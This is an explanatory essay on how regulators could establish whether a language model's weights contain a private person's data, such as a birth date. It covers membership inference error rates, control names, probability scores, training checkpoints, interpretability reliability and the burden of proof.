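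Some researchers have tried to control the errors instead. In *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) add a step to existing tests, meant to limit the expected share of flagged records that were not in the training data. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) aims to control error rates for both single documents and whole collections.

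Banaei and colleagues found that this kind of control leaves most training documents undetected. They mixed 4,832 training documents with an equal number of unseen ones and applied a standard procedure for keeping wrong accusations to about 5 percent. With their basic score, the procedure flagged none of the training documents. With a refined score, it flagged 54 of them, along with 3 unseen documents.

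Short forum posts were easier to identify. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate cutoff for each type of document, they caught 52 percent of posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, while wrongly flagging 1 percent of unseen posts. When they used an earlier published version of the model as the reference, usually the most an outsider would have, the average detection rate across all document types fell from 16.5 percent to 2.8 percent. Even the better figures depend on the assumption that the unseen documents resemble the training documents in every relevant way, so they weaken the objection but don't remove it.

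The objection matters less to an authority than to a private claimant. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, imagine a dispute in which the judge can't see the training data and the accused developer may have reworded it before training. When they fine-tuned models on text reworded to keep its meaning, membership inference tests became much less accurate. A data protection authority, however, can demand the training text and search it. If it finds Mia's post there, it doesn't need a statistical test to prove training use. Ertan and colleagues note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, an American copyright case about training on books, the court relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions.

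Membership inference could still help if a developer has deleted its training text, or if the authority suspects that the copy it received is incomplete. How reliable its results are then depends heavily on other evidence of how much of the text the developer used. With the basic score that Banaei and colleagues used, nearly every document flagged as training data is flagged wrongly if only 1 in 500 was in the training data. If internal emails show that the developer used about half of a forum's posts, a flag would be right 79 percent of the time.

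Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof that a model was trained on particular data. A website can plant random strings in its pages and later check whether a model assigns them unusually high probability. It can also watermark its text by favoring certain words in a secret pattern. Finally, someone can extract a long passage that a model would be extremely unlikely to produce by chance.

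The first method gives an exact limit on error. If a publisher picks a string at random from N possibilities, and the model had no access to it or to anything influenced by it, the chance that the string is among the model's k most likely is at most k/N. With nine-digit identifiers, N is a billion, so a top ranking by luck would be almost impossible.

### A correct birth date

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when Mia Müller, a vet in Husum, was born, and it correctly answers 23 May 1988. Mia is not a public figure, and she wants to know whether the date is in the weights.

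If the user could have guessed from Mia's career that she was born within a particular ten-year period, there are about 3,650 possible dates. The planted-string calculation roughly applies here too, because birth dates are close to random. If the model learned nothing that bears on Mia's date, its first choice has about a 1 in 3,650 chance of being correct.

The source of the training text also matters much less in Mia's case than in a copyright case. A model that reproduces a phrase from Harry Potter may have learned it from a fan site, so its output could wrongly suggest that it was trained on the book. But any page that gives Mia's birth date contains personal data about her, so it makes no difference which one the model learned from.

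The figure of 1 in 3,650 applies to one person and one guess. If the prompt mentions that she turned 38 this year, only about 365 dates remain. A tester who collects ten different dates and counts any match has about a 1 in 365 chance of a lucky match. If a million people ask a chatbot for their own birth dates and it guesses every time, about 274 will get the right answer. Those people are the most likely to complain, and the same selection effect applies to the true details in ChatGPT's story about Holmen.

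The chance that the model holds her date also depends on how likely it was to hold it before the test, so the 1 in 3,650 chance of a correct guess is not the chance that the model lacks the date. If a model that has retained the date gives it 80 percent of the time, a correct answer is 2,920 times as likely from that model as from one that is guessing (0.8 × 3,650). A correct answer would then raise a 1 percent prior chance that the model had retained the date to about 97 percent, but would raise a prior chance of 1 in 10,000 to only about 23 percent.

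The lower starting point may be realistic for a private person. When Luo and colleagues prompted models with people's names, they recovered fewer than 1 in 10,000 phone numbers. If the model also correctly gives Mia's birthplace, which it had a 1 in 100 chance of guessing, the 23 percent rises to about 96 percent, provided the two guesses would have been independent.

Asking the same question again does not help in this way. If the chatbot gives 23 May 1988 in nine out of ten attempts, it would be wrong to multiply 1/3,650 by itself nine times, because every attempt uses the same weights. If the model's most likely date for Mia were arbitrary, it would repeat that date just as often. Repetition shows how strongly the model favors an answer, but the chance that an arbitrary favorite is right remains about 1 in 3,650.

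A model's answer can be precise or consistent and still be wrong. In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked Meta's Llama 3.2 for the birthdays of 28 public figures and reported that it returned a precise date every time. A model can produce a precise date for anyone, so a tester has to check the dates against the real ones.

*Control names* show whether the answer is specific to Mia. The authority could ask the same question about 300 invented vets in Husum. If the chatbot gives 23 May 1988 for 6 of them, it is a date the chatbot produces often, and the chance of a lucky match is closer to 1 in 50. If the chatbot never gives that date for the invented vets, the authority can be about 95 percent confident that it does so less than 1 percent of the time. Lowering that limit to 1 in 3,650 would take about 11,000 names.

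With access to the model's probabilities, the authority needs far fewer names, because it can read off how likely the date is for each one. Staufer builds this comparison into a score. Counting only the tokens of the date, it is roughly

score = ln(p_Mia / p_generic) − α × average of ln(p_similar / p_generic)

Here p_Mia is the probability of the date after Mia's name, p_generic is its probability after a phrase such as "this person", and p_similar is its probability after a similar name. The number α sets how much the similar names count.

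Suppose the model gives the date a probability of 1 in 2 for Mia, 1 in 5,000 for "this person" and 1 in 4,000 for each similar name. With α set to 1, the score is 7.6. If the model gave the date a 40 percent probability for every other woman called Mia, the score would fall to 0.2, because the answer would depend on her first name rather than on who she is.

*Disabling search* can help show whether the date came from the weights or from a search. Ha and colleagues told Llama 3.2 in the prompt not to search the internet. With a chatbot that has a search tool, this works only if the model follows the instruction, so an authority should disconnect the tool and any saved memory instead. If the date still appears and wasn't in the prompt, the weights produced it. The model could still have guessed the date, so the authority also needs the control names.

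*Causal tracing* adds less. It would show that the answer depends on Mia's name, but the test with control names has already shown this with much less work. The expert can replace Husum with Kiel in the prompt to find out whether the town matters too. Tracing can't identify the page the model learned from.

A search of the training text might show how personal data got into the weights. Suppose the developer finds Mia's name and birth date in the results of a riding competition, copied on 12 websites. The authority then has evidence that the data was used in training, a model output that matches it, and a plausible explanation of how the date got into the weights. If the search finds nothing, the authority should ask whether it covered other spellings and date formats.

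The developer may also be able to test dependence without retraining, because developers often save copies of a model during training. Banaei and colleagues compared such copies with those from their nearly identical second run. A document's effect was close to zero until the model reached it in training, then rose sharply and faded. About 39 percent of the peak remained after 4,000 to 6,000 further updates to the weights, and 19 percent after 12,000 to 16,000. A developer that knows when the competition results appeared in training could compare the copies saved just before and just after. It would again need a control group, this time of comparable people whose dates weren't in that stretch of text.

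### Harm that no single answer reveals

The birth date is a convenient test because a single answer is either right or wrong. Some privacy harms can't be checked this way. *Beyond Disclosure* describes harm from a chain of steps, each lawful and necessary to the result, that together move information from the setting where someone shared it into one with different rules.

Its main example is a cancer survivor who has the right under national law to keep the diagnosis from insurers. The survivor tells a chatbot that they fear the cancer will return, and the chatbot's memory feature saves this. When the chatbot later helps fill in an insurance form, its draft never mentions cancer but refers to regular hospital visits and a "health-related" career break. The insurer's software then rates the applicant as a higher risk.

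The information in this example comes from saved conversations, so it is not evidence about what weights contain. But the same thing could happen with fragments from the weights. Suppose a model gives three answers about Mia: she gave up driving for a year, she sees a neurologist in Kiel, and she once spoke at a patients' meeting. An extraction test that searches for the word "epilepsy" would find nothing. An authority would have to compare what someone could conclude from all three answers with what they could conclude from the answers of a model trained without her data.

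An inference about someone's health is harder to interpret as evidence because, as *Beyond Disclosure* acknowledges, it is difficult to separate from a model's general ability to reason. The more steps there are between the fragments and the conclusion, the more of the conclusion may come from general medical knowledge.

### Is it necessary to look inside the model?

An authority can usually find that a model contains personal data without knowing which neurons produced the output. The EDPB's test is whether someone could get personal data out of a model, and a well-controlled output shows that someone has. The Munich court relied on outputs in this way when it found song lyrics in OpenAI's models. In Mia's case, an authority could do the same if the chatbot gives her birth date with search disabled, gives other dates for the control names, and was trained on text that includes the riding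 results.

Access to the weights matters when something hides the model's answer. If the chatbot refuses to discuss private people, the authority can run the weights without the product's filters and read the probability the model assigns to Mia's date. This still tests the model's output, only at an earlier point than an ordinary user sees, so it does not require interpretability research.

Interpretability methods are more useful when the developer has changed the weights themselves, because a model trained to refuse still refuses after someone removes the filters. A probe might then show that the network's activity still carries information the model no longer outputs, as Goel and colleagues found in models after unlearning. That result would justify further investigation, but the authority should still try to recover the fact, for example by restricting the model's output to valid dates.

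A developer could also overwrite the date. Ha and colleagues propose training a model on about ten examples that give a false value, so that it associates Mia with an invented birthday. They report that attackers who had the weights could not recover the original values. This may be a good remedy, but it complicates an investigation. A chatbot that consistently gives a wrong date may never have held the right one, or its developer may have overwritten it. An investigator would need an earlier copy of the weights or the developer's records to tell which.

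People who complain about chatbots may attach a screenshot in which the chatbot explains where it got their data. That explanation is also generated text, so it cannot substitute for a technical finding. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes what an interpretability result would have to show before a model's account of itself could count as evidence. Researchers would have to identify an internal state without relying on the account, then change that state while keeping the prompt the same. If the account changed to match, it would at least depend on the state it describes.

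Proving absence is much harder, with or without internal evidence. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) explains why. If two explanations differ only in something an investigator can't observe, more observations of the same kind can't decide between them. For example, a chatbot may refuse to give Mia's birth date because it doesn't have it or because a filter withholds it. More refusals would not distinguish these cases, but running the weights without the filter might.

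A negative result from examining the network's internals can also mislead. Méloux and colleagues point out that large networks often have several routes to the same answer, so when researchers switch off one part, others may compensate. If a developer switches off a group of neurons and the birth date still appears, those neurons may still have been one of several sources for it. If a probe finds nothing, the information may be present in a form the probe can't read.

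The best evidence that a model doesn't contain Mia's data comes from how the developer prepared the data and trained the model. If the developer can show that it removed every page about her before training, or that it trained with a strict limit on the influence of any one person's data, it doesn't have to prove the data's absence by testing the finished model.

Where such evidence is missing, the burden of proof may decide the case. If the tests are inconclusive, a developer that says its model is anonymous will fail, but Mia may also fail if she sues for compensation. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* suggests asking whether a proposed action would be justified under every explanation that the evidence allows. Ordering the developer to keep Mia's birth date out of its next model would meet that test, but ordering it to delete the current model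 immediately probably would not.

### What would make the evidence reliable?

Interpretability research has no agreed standards yet for use in disputes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls it uncertain how progress in the field will translate into better governance, mainly because many technical problems remain. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how the same kind of network produced its behavior. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare.

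Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how serious this can be, using GPT-2 small and a simple task. The model should continue a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a coin to" with "Anna". Mahale ran one software library for finding circuits with thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and turned each circuit into a standard statement of the kind a company might file under the AI Act.

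Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a statement, and two statements picked at random differed 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement, at 41.1 percent, attributed the behavior to the model's early layers, and the next, at 28.5 percent, to its late layers, so two honest experts could have given a court opposite answers. Fixing the most influential setting reduced the disagreement only to 59.4 percent. Circuits of the same size did agree more often than random ones, so the circuits were not meaningless.

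The study covers one small model and one task, and it concerns where a behavior comes from. An authority only needs to know whether the weights supply Mia's birth date, rather than which layer holds it, and experts may agree more often on whether they do. Mahale proposes accepting a statement only if a large share of the reasonable setups, such as 95 percent, lead to it. That rule would work for this narrower question. The authority should fix the list of setups before anyone runs the test, so that neither side can search for the settings that suit it.

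Controls are just as important. Lan and colleagues recommend running each method on random networks, testing it on new examples, reporting failures, and changing the network to check whether a supposed cause has an effect. Méloux and colleagues add that a control should match the claim. Comparing the model with a network that has random weights can show whether a probe is detecting something the model learned in training. Testing whether the model learned it from the training text about Mia requires a copy of the model trained without that text.

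Every method also needs known error rates, which developers could measure using fictional people. A developer could write pages about 200 invented vets with random birth dates and add the pages about 100 of them to the training data. After training, an examiner who doesn't know which 100 were included would apply the test to all 200. If the test finds 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1 of the others, a negative result for Mia is meaningful, but it would be almost meaningless if the test found only 5. The invented pages would have to resemble the real ones in length, wording and number of copies, because a test that works for a date repeated 50 times may miss one that appeared once.

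Replication requires a second team to start from the weights, not from the first team's notes. Each team should receive Mia's name mixed in with the control names, without being told which is hers, and should report every prompt it tried. A single choice, such as whether to set separate cutoffs for different types of document, can change the result severalfold.

For any of these findings, an independent expert, not just the developer, must be able to run the exact version of the model that Mia complained about, without filters and with its probabilities visible, and to search the training text. Copies of the model saved during training and the logs of Mia's conversation would also help. The developer has a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, and the training text and logs contain other people's personal data. An authority could address both concerns by having its experts work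 on the developer's premises, on a computer without a network connection, and take away only the results.
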